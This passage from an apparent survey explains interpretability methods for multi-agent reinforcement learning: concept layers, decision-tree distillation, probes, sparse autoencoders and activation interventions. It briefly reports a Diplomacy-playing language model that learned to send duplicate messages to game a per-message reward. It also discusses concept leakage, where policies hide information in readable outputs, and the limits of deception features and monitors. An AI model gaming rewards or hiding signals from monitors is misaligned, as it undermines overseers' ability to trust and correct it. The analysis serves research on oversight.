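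| | All concepts | Some concepts and a residual | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation, 2 v 2** | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| **Simulation, 3 v 3** | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| **Simulation, 5 v 5** | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| **Real robots, 2 v 2** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Real robots, concepts corrected** | 0.95 | 0.00 | – |

The simulated figures come from only two training runs per policy, with 100 test games each. For the policy with some concepts, the two-against-two result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Some runs did about as well as the all-concept policy and others did much worse.

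The orientation and position concepts mattered most. An all-concept policy retrained without them won only 23% of two-against-two games. Adding a residual to the remaining three concepts raised this to 51%, so the residual recovered some of the missing information.

The policy without concepts is a weak baseline because its robots drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever the attackers did. It did no worse on real robots because it hardly reacted to its observations, so it lost little when they became unreliable.

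### Correcting the concepts on real robots

The real games used four small wheeled robots in an area six feet square, with cameras tracking their positions. The policies had trained only in simulation, but real robots accelerate and turn differently, and a tagged robot has to drive out of the way instead of disappearing. The all-concept policy's predictions became much worse. It chose the wrong target 92% of the time, compared with 20% in simulation, and its average squared error for orientation rose from 0.10 to 3.48.

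Zabounidis and colleagues then intervened with a program that overwrote wrong concept values with correct ones at every time step, before the final layers used them. The all-concept policy won 19 of 20 games, up from 5. Its final layers receive only the concepts, so correcting all of them bypasses the encoder. The fault was therefore in the encoder, and the final layers worked well on real robots. The experiment doesn't show whether a person could notice and correct wrong values in time, because the program had access to the correct ones.

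Correcting only some of the concepts gave mixed results for the same policy:

| Concepts corrected | Wins in 20 real games |
|---|---|
| **None** | 5 |
| **Range, strategy and target** | 4 |
| **Orientation and position** | 16 |
| **All except strategy** | 12 |
| **All** | 19 |

Correcting four concepts led to 12 wins in 20 games, compared with 16 in 20 for correcting two. Zabounidis and colleagues think fixing range and target made the policy's strategy predictions worse, but with so few games, the difference could easily be due to chance.

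Correcting concepts lowered the wins of the policy with a residual from 2 to 0. That drop could also be chance, but correction clearly didn't help. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the residual carried errors from the encoder, which nobody could correct because the residual's values are unlabeled. Across all the simulated and real tests, the rise from 5 wins to 19 was the only statistically significant effect of correcting concepts.

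In simulation, the concepts affected behaviour in ways that matched their names. When the experimenters forced the range concept to "in range", defenders tagged far more often. When they forced the strategy concept to "left", the defenders moved left to intercept. Forcing both defenders to have the same target made them win less often.

The concepts fit this game closely because people designed them for it. The strategy concept has three values, one for each script the attackers follow. An attacker that started left and then cut across to the right would fit none of the three values, and the study did not test opponents that adapt.

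### Using interventions to find out who is cooperating

Grupen used interventions to damage concepts on purpose. If overwriting a concept with an uninformative value lowers the team's reward, the team was relying on it. Grupen's policies choose actions from concepts alone, without a residual, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $L_C$ is the error in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts.

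Grupen trained ten sets of policies for a kitchen where two cooks make tomato soup, and tested each for 100 games with each of five random seeds. To test for coordination, Grupen overwrote everything that each cook's policy predicted about its partner. This made the reward collapse for a team in which one cook fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes, but the reward did not fall for a team whose cooks worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen. In a different kitchen, where a counter divides the room and the cooks have to pass each other ingredients, the intervention brought every team's reward close to zero.

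Grupen then overwrote one concept at a time in teams that did coordinate. Only overwriting the partner's orientation lowered the reward. The reward might have fallen because a fixed orientation was unlike anything the policy had met in training. To check this, Grupen substituted orientation values that the policy had often produced itself, and versions of them pointing in the other three directions. The reward fell every time. When Grupen retrained the agents without an orientation concept, they came to depend on another single cue, whether the partner was holding soup. Agents that rely on one cue are likely to fail with a partner whose habits make that cue misleading, which may partly explain why agents trained together do badly with unfamiliar partners.

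The same method can find lazy agents. This time Grupen overwrote what an agent's policy predicted about the agent itself, such as its own position. When both cooks were productive, the reward fell sharply. When only one was productive but both shared a workspace, it fell slightly, and when one cook never moved, overwriting its concepts had no effect. The drop in reward is a rough measure of each agent's contribution, but it could miss an agent that helps without reacting to anything, such as a predator that blocks a gap by staying in it.

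In Capture the Flag, Grupen intervened at intervals during training. At one point the red team, which had been losing, started to win. One red agent now depended on concepts about itself, the blue attacker and the red flag, which suggested it was defending. The other depended on both flags and all the other agents, which suggested it was attacking. Recordings of the games confirmed both roles.

Clean Up was harder to interpret. Interventions changed the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 together, as if the two were cooperating. Grupen looked further by drawing a graph that links interventions with similar outcomes. For each intervention $i$, the method finds a few others whose outcomes together predict its own:

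$$\min_{\beta_i} \left\| X_i - X_{\setminus i}\, \beta_i \right\|_2^2 + \alpha \left\| \beta_i \right\|_1$$

$X_i$ lists the outcomes of intervention $i$, such as each agent's reward, and $X_{\setminus i}$ lists the outcomes of the other interventions. The $\alpha$ term pushes most of the weights in $\beta_i$ to zero, and each nonzero weight becomes a link.

Grupen illustrates this with a small game. Agents 1 and 2 each earn 1 point for pulling the correct one of two levers. If both succeed, Agent 1 then chooses between two doors, one of which is worth another point. Agent 1 normally earns 2 points. If we randomize its choice of door, it earns $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ on average. If we instead randomize Agent 2's choice of lever, Agent 1 reaches the doors only half the time and again averages 1.5. The graph links the two interventions, which suggests that Agent 1's second point depends on Agent 2.

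In Clean Up, the graph had no link between Agents 1 and 2. It linked two of Agent 1's own concepts, the nearest pollution and the orientation of Agent 4, which was cleaning the river. Agent 1 waited for Agent 4 to leave for the river and then ate the apples that grew where Agent 4 had been. When either concept was wrong, Agent 1 collided with Agent 2. Agent 1 was free-riding on Agent 4, and its apparent cooperation with Agent 2 was accidental. The links show only which interventions have similar outcomes, so Grupen also had to watch the agents' behavior to find this explanation.

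### When concepts carry hidden information

All of this assumes that a concept encodes only the information it is named for. Training can undermine that assumption, a problem researchers call concept leakage, because the final layers will use any information that improves the reward. For example, a policy might predict an attacker's position as 0.50 when a teammate is nearby and 0.51 when it isn't. A person would read both as the same position, but the final layers could use the difference to detect the teammate. With the weight of 10 used in robot tag, the penalty for an error of 0.01 is only $10 \times 0.01^2 = 0.001$.

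Grupen tested for leakage in Clean Up by replacing every predicted concept with its true value at every step. This erases any hidden signal, so a policy that relied on one should do worse. The average reward fell slightly, which suggests some leakage, but not much. In the kitchen, Grupen also trained a version in which the reward could influence only the layers after the concept layer. This removes the incentive to hide information in the concept layer, and the agents did about as well.

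The robot tag results also suggest that leakage was small in the all-concept policies. Correcting every concept in simulation raised their win rates from 0.83 to 0.84 with two robots per team, from 0.74 to 0.80 with three, and from 0.78 to 0.86 with five. If the final layers had depended on hidden signals, these rates should have fallen.

A residual layer is harder to check because it is meant to carry unnamed information. Even complete whitening would remove only correlation, and uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, suppose a concept $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and a residual number equals $x^2$. Their correlation is zero, but the residual still reveals whether $x$ is 0.

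### Concepts that the agents discover

Designing and labelling concepts by hand takes work, and people may leave out something important. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, instead let cooperating agents learn their own concepts and gave those concepts meanings afterwards.

Each agent's network summarises what the agent has seen and done, and uses the summary to fill a fixed number of concept slots. Every slot has one set of numbers for "present", $c^+$, and another for "absent", $c^-$. The network estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present and mixes the two:

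$$c = p\,c^+ + (1 - p)\,c^-$$

Two extra training tasks help ensure that the concepts carry information about the game. One network learns to reconstruct an agent's observation from that agent's concepts. Another learns to compress the whole team's concepts into a short summary and reconstruct the full state of the game from it. The policy uses that summary to weight each concept, then estimates each action's value from the weighted concepts. To encourage exploration, agents also receive a bonus for reaching situations in which their next concepts are hard to predict.

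To name the concepts, Sun and colleagues measure how much the reconstruction of each observed feature changes when a concept changes slightly. They then match each feature to one concept so that the total sensitivity is as high as possible. This procedure always produces a match, so a concept that affects an enemy's health and a teammate's position almost equally would still get a single name.

In one StarCraft battle, Concept 9 became much more active just as the team began a counter-attack. Sun and colleagues associate the concept with a particular enemy unit in that run. One agent's measured dependence was split almost evenly between two teammates at the start, but after the counter-attack began, its dependence on a distant teammate that was chasing an enemy rose to 0.541. They interpret this as support for whoever is engaging the main target, though the change is small and comes from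 a single battle. A stronger test would be to overwrite Concept 9 and see whether the counter-attack stops.

Larger battles needed more concepts. Sun and colleagues compared 8, 16 and 24 concepts per agent, and 8 were too few on a difficult map with eight allied units. With 24 per agent, a person following that team would have to read 192 concepts at every step. Nobody defines learned concepts in advance, so they have no true values. An operator therefore can't correct them as the program corrected the robots' concepts, and Grupen's leakage test doesn't apply.

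### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree compares one observed number with a threshold at each branching point, so it doesn't need concepts. For an agent heading for a landmark, the tree might first check whether the landmark is to the left and then whether it is above, with a movement at the end of each branch. A tree's depth is the largest number of comparisons it can make before reaching an action.

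Trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning, so a common approach is to train a network first and then have a tree imitate it. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended a single-agent method of this kind called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Train an expert network by ordinary reinforcement learning, including a network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action.
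2. Let the current tree play some games and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the expert plays instead.
3. Label every recorded state with the action the expert would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a sample of the data in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

5. Train a new tree on this sample.
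6. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that does best in test games.

The tree plays in step 2 because its mistakes lead to situations that the expert would avoid. If the data came only from the expert's games, the tree would never learn how to recover.

In step 4, $V(s)$ is the value of following the expert, so $w(s)$ is the value lost by making the worst possible move instead. Suppose a predator far from its prey can expect 5 points from its best move and 4.8 from its worst, while next to the prey it can expect 5 and 1. The weights are 0.2 and 4, so the second state is 20 times as likely to enter the sample. A small tree can't copy everything the expert does, and the weighting makes it concentrate on states where a mistake loses many points.

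### Trees that have to work together

Milani and colleagues' simpler multi-agent version, IVIPER, trains a tree for one agent at a time while expert networks control all the others. It works well if only one agent will use a tree. If the whole team uses trees, each tree has to play with other trees after training only with expert teammates.

MAVIPER trains the trees together. All of them play in the games that supply the data, and the algorithm grows them in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it predicts what each teammate's finished tree would do in every recorded state. It drops a state if too few of the trees would act correctly there, because one agent's correct move helps little when its teammates make mistakes. It also changes the weights by averaging the loss from a bad move over what other agents might do, instead of assuming they act like experts.

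In physical deception, two defenders should cover both landmarks. In MAVIPER's trees, each defender mostly used information about a different landmark, while in IVIPER's, both mostly used information about the real target, which makes the target easier for the adversary to identify. With a maximum tree depth of 4, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in 77% of episodes against a mixture of adversaries, compared with 33% for IVIPER's.

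But growing the trees together is slow. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, introduced a faster method, HYDRAVIPER, which trains each tree separately on a sample chosen for the whole team. A state's weight is the team's average value under expert play, minus its average value under the worst combination of moves the team could make:

$$w_{\text{team}}(o) = \bar V(o) - \min_{a_{\text{team}}} \bar Q(o, a_{\text{team}})$$

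All the trees therefore learn from the same states, the ones where the team's joint choice matters.

HYDRAVIPER also plays fewer games. After the first round, it collects only enough new data to replace states where the choice of action made little difference. When choosing the final trees, it gives more test games to promising candidates, using the score

$$\hat\mu_m + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln B}{n_m}}$$

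where $\hat\mu_m$ is candidate $m$'s average result so far, $n_m$ is the number of test games it has played, and $B$ is the total number available. With $B = 5{,}000$ and $c = 4$, a candidate with 50 games gets a bonus of 0.83 and one with 200 games gets 0.41. A candidate that has played little therefore gets another chance, while one that keeps doing badly soon stops using up games.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two particle-world tasks and on traffic lights along two simulated German roads, with a maximum depth of 4:

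| | Expert network | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative navigation:** penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Training time | – | 41 minutes | 5.9 hours | 3.4 minutes |
| **Physical deception:** defenders' reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
| Training time | – | 34 minutes | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| **Cologne, three junctions:** queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
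| Training time | – | 9.4 hours | 10.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| **Ingolstadt, seven junctions:** queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
| Training time | – | 21.0 hours | 14.5 hours | 3.1 hours |

In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's performance in about one-hundredth of the time. This comparison excludes the time spent training the expert network, which took 60,000 episodes in the particle worlds.

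The team-based weights become slow to compute as teams grow, because the algorithm must consider every combination of the team's moves. The seven Ingolstadt junctions have 1,944 combinations. Splitting them into two groups of neighbouring junctions left the larger group with 72 and cut the running time by 20%, without making performance worse.

### When a tree is too large to read

A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 comparisons and 16 endings, while one of depth 6 can have 63 comparisons and 64 endings. Following a single decision is easy in both, but knowing everything the agent might do requires reading the whole tree. In a team, three trees with 16 endings each have up to $16^3 = 4{,}096$ combinations of endings, and seven have up to about 268 million, although many of these combinations may never occur.

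Deeper trees aren't always better. In Chen and colleagues' tests, trees of depth 4 did better than those of depths 2 and 3 and slightly better than those of depth 5. The researchers suspect they had too little data to coordinate deeper trees.

Soft decision trees perform better on difficult games, but are harder to read. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' *MIXRTs* (2022), each branching point combines all the observed numbers $o$ with a memory of earlier steps $h$, and sends part of the decision each way. The share that goes left is

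$$p = \sigma(w_o \cdot o + w_h \cdot h + b)$$

where $w_o$, $w_h$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the sum inside the brackets is 0.4, then 60% goes left and 40% goes right. Every ending contributes to the result, so no single path explains an action.

Each tree has a depth of only 3, but each agent uses 32 of them. With seven branching points per tree, every decision requires 224 weighted sums. Another 16 trees compute how much each agent contributes to the team's value. Liu and colleagues report that the system has fewer parameters than QMIX, for example 20,880 against 46,058 on a StarCraft map with three units per side. But a person still couldn't follow 224 weighted sums by hand, so a low parameter count is a poor measure of how readable a policy is.

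### Whether readable policies perform worse

Grupen's concept policies performed as well as ordinary PPO in all the test games when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or less, although researchers often assume that a readable policy must give up some performance. Performance fell when $\lambda$ was above 0.75. At 5 or more, it dropped to zero in everything except the simplest kitchen, because training prioritized predicting concepts over earning reward.

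The robot tag study is weak evidence that concepts improve performance, because its policy without concepts had barely learned to play. The concept policies also had extra help in training from a program that supplied the correct value of every concept. Sun and colleagues' agents won more than 90% of games on one difficult StarCraft map and outperformed the standard methods. But without the exploration bonus, the agents got stuck with poor strategies on that map, so much of their advantage may be unrelated to readability.

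Decision trees allow a more direct test because they copy a particular network. In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER's penalty was 18% higher than its expert's, and none of the tree methods matched the expert. On the Ingolstadt road, HYDRAVIPER's queues were 14% shorter than the expert's. A tree can outperform the network it imitates because the algorithm keeps the trees that score best in test games, even if others copy the expert more closely. In every game that Milani and colleagues tried, a team kept at least 75% of its performance when a MAVIPER tree of depth 6 replaced one agent's network.

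How much performance an interpretable policy loses therefore depends on whether a few comparisons or a short list of concepts contain what the agent needs to know for its task. The loss is large when they leave out something essential, as when they omitted the robots' orientation and position.

### Whether readable policies are safer

Readable policies make some faults easier to find. Milani and colleagues could see from the trees that both of IVIPER's defenders were giving away the target, and Grupen found cooks that depended on a single cue about their partner. People can also check a small tree completely against certain rules. For example, someone could check that a robot never tries to tag when no opponent is in range by inspecting every branch that ends in a tag and the comparisons along it.

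Concepts that help people find a policy's faults don't necessarily prevent them. On real robots, the all-concept policy won 5 games and the policy without concepts won 7, which is too close to say which was better. An operator reading the all-concept policy's concepts would have seen the wrong target 92% of the time. The readout might have created false confidence unless the operator could also see the robots and had time to compare.

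A correction can also cause new problems. When Zabounidis and colleagues corrected only orientation and position, the robots won more often but also collided more with other robots, which made those robots easier to tag. Judged by win rate, this is an improvement, but the collisions could be dangerous around people.

Small trees may also be easier to exploit in competitive games. In Milani and colleagues' trees, each ending names one action, so the agent always responds to the same observation in the same way. A specially trained opponent could exploit that predictability, as in Littman's football game. Milani and colleagues tested their trees against several kinds of opponent, but none had trained specifically to beat them. Hiding the tree would not be much protection, because Gleave and colleagues' adversaries learned to beat robots without seeing inside their networks. It might be better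 to store probabilities at each ending, such as "left 60%, right 40%", which would make the agent less predictable and keep the tree just as easy to read.

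## Reading what trained networks represent

Most strong game-playing agents are ordinary neural networks, without a concept layer or a decision tree that a person could follow. To find out what such a network has learned, researchers record its activations and look for patterns that match facts about the game.

### How a probe works

Each probe predicts one named fact from the activations. To test whether a predator's network represents "the prey is cornered", a researcher would:

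1. Let the trained policy play many games and record its internal state $h$ at every step.
2. Label each step "yes" or "no" using the simulator's record of where everyone was.
3. Fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that this formula gives a high probability on the "yes" steps and a low one on the others:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

4. Test the probe on games that it was not fitted to.

The policy never changes. Suppose $h$ contains two numbers, 1 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and $b$ is −0.5. The sum in the brackets is 1, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.73.

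Researchers often score a probe by its area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random "yes" step than to a random "no" step, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy can mislead when a fact is rare. If the prey is cornered in 5% of steps, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 50%.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the policy uses it. Suppose one unit tracks the colour of the floor, but no later layer uses that unit. A probe could read the colour perfectly, yet changing the unit would never alter a move. Some information also passes through from the observations, so a probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one, or with the raw observations, shows what training added. To learn whether the policy uses a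 piece of information, researchers have to intervene, as Zabounidis and Grupen did with concepts.

### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used probes on DeepMind agents that played a version of the game *Quake III Arena*. Each of the two teams has two players, a base and a flag. To score, a player carries the other team's flag home while its own team's flag is safe there. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. A dropped flag is "stray" until a player touches it. The agents received only the screen image and the game's points, and trained on many different generated maps.

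The researchers trained 30 agents together, choosing teammates and opponents of similar skill for each game. A win or loss after five minutes was too little feedback to learn from, so each agent also had its own rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag. Agents that did badly copied a better agent's network and rewards, sometimes with small random changes. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

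Jaderberg and colleagues then wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later. The resulting 200 features included whether the agent was carrying a flag, whether its teammate had recently been in view, and whether it was about to enter the other team's base. They fitted a probe for each feature, using 4.5 million game situations. The probe for whether both flags were stray had an AUC of 91% on their agent, compared with 70% on an agent trained by self-play. The two agents differed in their memory, training partners and rewards, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

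Probes at different stages of training showed that the agent first learned about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. It learned about tagging and its teammate's situation later.

Some facts could be read from a single neuron. For each fact, Jaderberg and colleagues looked for the neuron and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no" over 100 games, and kept neurons that were more than 97% accurate. One was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. Early in training, after about 45,000 games, this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games one neuron carried it. Such a neuron would be easy to monitor, but they did not report switching it off, so we don't know whether the agent relied on it to support its teammate.

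In a tournament with 40 human players, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. Two professional games testers then played against a fixed pair of agents. When every game had a new map, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. But when they played repeatedly on one complex map, they were winning consistently after six hours. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. The 200 probes would not have revealed this weakness, because they covered the state of the game and not the agents' habits.

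### What a football player's network keeps

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, compared probes on a network's internal state with probes on its raw observations. Their players were simulated humanoids in teams of two, which had to learn to run and get up after a fall as well as to pass and shoot. The comparison gave three patterns:

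| Fact | Easier to read from | What the network seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is on the ground** | Both about equally | Keeps what the observations already make plain |
| **The agent is closest to the ball, its teammate is closest, or the agent is shooting** | Internal state | Works the fact out and makes it easy to read |
| **A teammate has fallen** | Raw observations | Loses some of the information |

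The middle row is better evidence that the agent uses the information than a successful probe alone, because training is unlikely to sharpen information that doesn't help the agent play. The last row suggests that a teammate's fall had little effect on the agent's decisions. A monitor based only on the network's internal state could therefore miss an event that was obvious on the pitch.

Agents whose internal states better predicted future events also had higher skill ratings. This is only a correlation, and longer training may improve both.

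Liu and colleagues also ran a causal test from the outside. They moved one object, such as the ball or a teammate, to a random place and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed:

$$\text{CPD}(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi(\cdot \mid s_{b'}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_b) \big) \right]$$

Here $s_b$ is the original situation, $s_{b'}$ is the same situation with object $b$ moved, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate, and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end, these ratios had fallen below 5 and 10. The trained policy responds to its teammate's position, but the test can't show which internal numbers carry the effect. The response was fairly weak in practice. In a set-up designed to make passing worthwhile, the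 player with the ball kicked it towards the teammate's side only 60% of the time.

### Representing a partner's abilities

An agent can observe a teammate's position, but it can only infer the teammate's skills and goals from what the teammate does. Finding those skills and goals in the agent's memory is therefore more informative than finding the position there.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for such knowledge in *Overcooked*. Partners varied in their speed at preparing ingredients and at serving soup. The agent had a memory and an extra action that chose its partner's job. It was trained only to deliver soup, not to predict its partner's speed.

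At the start of a game, probes on the agent's memory identified the partner's speed no better than chance, but they improved as the game went on. The agent also tended to give partners the job they were faster at, including partners it had not trained with. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, soup production recovered, and the agent's memory moved towards the pattern it normally showed with that kind of partner.

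The probes did much worse on agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs, and worse on these than on agents that had trained with only one partner. Because the researchers changed the training conditions, this comparison is a causal test of what makes the representation form, but it doesn't test whether the policy uses the representation. A probe might, for example, be reading how much soup the pair has made, which depends on the partner's speed. A more direct test would be to copy the agent's memory from a game with a fast server into a game with a slow one and check whether the agent starts assigning the wrong job. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which an agent starts a new game with its memory from an earlier one.

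### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only answer a question that somebody has thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns in a network's activations without any labels, and people name the patterns afterwards. Researchers use it mostly on language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The basic version works as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations $x$ at one layer.
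2. Convert them into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and replace every negative number with zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

3. Try to rebuild the original activations from the features:

$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \| x - \hat x \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

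5. Collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.

Suppose step 2 first gives 2.1, −0.7, −1.3 and 0.4. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves 2.1, 0, 0 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.25$. Dropping the last feature would lower the penalty by 0.04, so the feature is worth keeping only if dropping it would raise the rebuilding error by more than 0.04. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder to describe each piece of text with a few features out of many thousands.

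The names in step 5 are guesses and need testing. A feature labelled "betrayal" may respond to the word, to a style of writing, or to any discussion of broken promises.

### Language models trained on *Diplomacy*

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study how a language model changed as it learned *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over territory. Their data came from two training runs, one successful and one not, with 6,400 game records in total.

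A Qwen3 model played the games, but the autoencoder was for a different model, Gemma 3, which processed the written records of those games. The features therefore describe what the Qwen3 model wrote, including its written reasoning, but not the computation that produced it.

The researchers looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training. A language model described these features, rated how interesting they were, and grouped similar ones. In a second method, language models summarised the games and suggested what had changed.

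The grouped features included adopting a Napoleon-like persona with royal titles, asking questions to gather intelligence, and self-correcting mid-thought. The summaries showed broader changes, such as growing hostility to Germany and fewer errors with the game's tools.

Yan and colleagues tested these hypotheses in three ways. Three developers of the training environment rated whether each was worth exploring. An AI judge tried to tell early training samples from late ones, with and without the hypothesis. Thirty-two volunteers did a similar task.

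| Source of hypotheses | Developers' rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Significantly helped the AI judge | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| **Grouped features** | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| **Single features** | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | – |

The developers gave the summaries their highest ratings, although these helped the volunteers least. Some hypotheses lowered the volunteers' accuracy. One about diplomacy in foreign languages lowered it by 28 percentage points, partly because several samples contained no foreign language. The hypothesis about the imperial persona raised it by 35 points. These figures are rough, because the volunteers gave only about 15 responses per hypothesis. The short samples also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because summaries describe patterns that develop over a whole game.

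The method found a fault in training. The model earned 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A plain text search confirmed both trends. Checking the reward alone would not have revealed that the habit had spread from a rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one.

In the unsuccessful run, one feature showed that the model had not learned to use the tool for ending a phase. The difference between the runs was visible from batch 6 of training, but their rewards did not diverge until batch 9. With only one run of each kind, it is hard to know how often such an early difference would correctly predict failure.

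Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games per condition and a $t$-statistic of 2.91, which would be clearly significant. But if the reported spreads are standard deviations, a $t$-statistic of 2.91 would require 20 games per condition. Ten games would give about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The test also can't show which of the ten hypotheses helped.

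### A "deception" feature is not a lie detector

Feature names are especially easy to over-interpret when they sound relevant to safety. In a small hackathon experiment, copies of Llama 3.3 70B played up to 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with instructions such as "always cooperate" or "always defect". An autoencoder feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" was strongly active in a defecting agent. But in follow-up runs, features related to deception were active almost regardless of the agent's strategy.

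A feature that responds to nearly every strategy can't separate honest players from dishonest ones. An agent that defects because it was told to is also not necessarily deceiving anyone. The instructions described two prisoners who could betray each other, so the features may have responded only to the subject of betrayal. Researchers could test this by giving the same text to a model that only has to summarise the game and checking whether the features are just as active.

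### Changing activations to test a cause

Interventions on language-model agents show that a signal can be readable without being usable for control. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a readout that predicts how committed an agent is to its next action. Its predictions correlated with measured commitment at 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used only length. The researchers then tried to push the agent towards a chosen action by adding a direction to its activations. This worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction.

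A policy may use information even when an intervention on that information fails to change its action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a single agent moved towards a goal, and probes could read its situation from its activations. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a similar game where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at one layer changed the action in none of 456 attempts, while replacing them at every layer always changed it. In 144 control cases where the best action should have stayed the same, the agent's action did not change. The single-layer replacements failed because the agent was using information spread over many layers.

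Both experiments involved one agent. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. In a game between agents, the inputs change because each agent's action becomes part of what the other sees next.

### When the cause lies between the agents

Suppose two agents both follow the rule "do what my partner did last time". Agent 1 happens to start by cooperating and Agent 2 by defecting:

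| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Agent 2** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

The two agents alternate forever, although neither network contains a rule about alternating. A perfect reading of Agent 1 would reveal only the rule "copy my partner". Explaining the alternation requires both agents' rules and their opening moves. If Agent 1 played instead with a partner that always cooperates, it would cooperate in every round.

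In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) propose studying groups at three levels: the individual agents, the messages between them, and the system as a whole. One aim is to trace how harmful content passes from one agent's message through particular parts of another's network. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that a monitor could label a group's behaviour correctly and still explain little about the internal mechanisms behind it.

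*Neural Synchrony Between Socially* (2026) relates the similarity between two language models' internal states to how well they interact. But two models that read the same conversation may have similar states for that reason alone, so comparing their activations doesn't settle what they represent.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small language models played ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without communication, the models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time on average. When each could send a one-sentence message before acting, this fell to 18.9%.

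The researchers first edited the messages while keeping the history of the game fixed. In the Qwen model, a partner's real message reduced expected switching by 21 percentage points more than irrelevant text presented in the same way, so the content mattered. The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done, an interaction that studying either one separately would hide. In the Gemma model, replacing a message about mutual benefit with a self-interested one moved expected switching by 11.9 points in one direction after one partner action, and by 24.3 points in the opposite direction after the other.

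They then intervened inside Qwen and another model, Falcon, during the prisoner's dilemma. They found the average difference between a layer's activations after mutual-benefit messages and after self-interested ones, balancing the partner's previous actions so that these would not explain the difference. Scaled to length 1, this gave a direction $d$, which they removed from the activations $h$ at each choice of action:

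$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $d$ is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The part along $d$ disappears and the rest stays the same.

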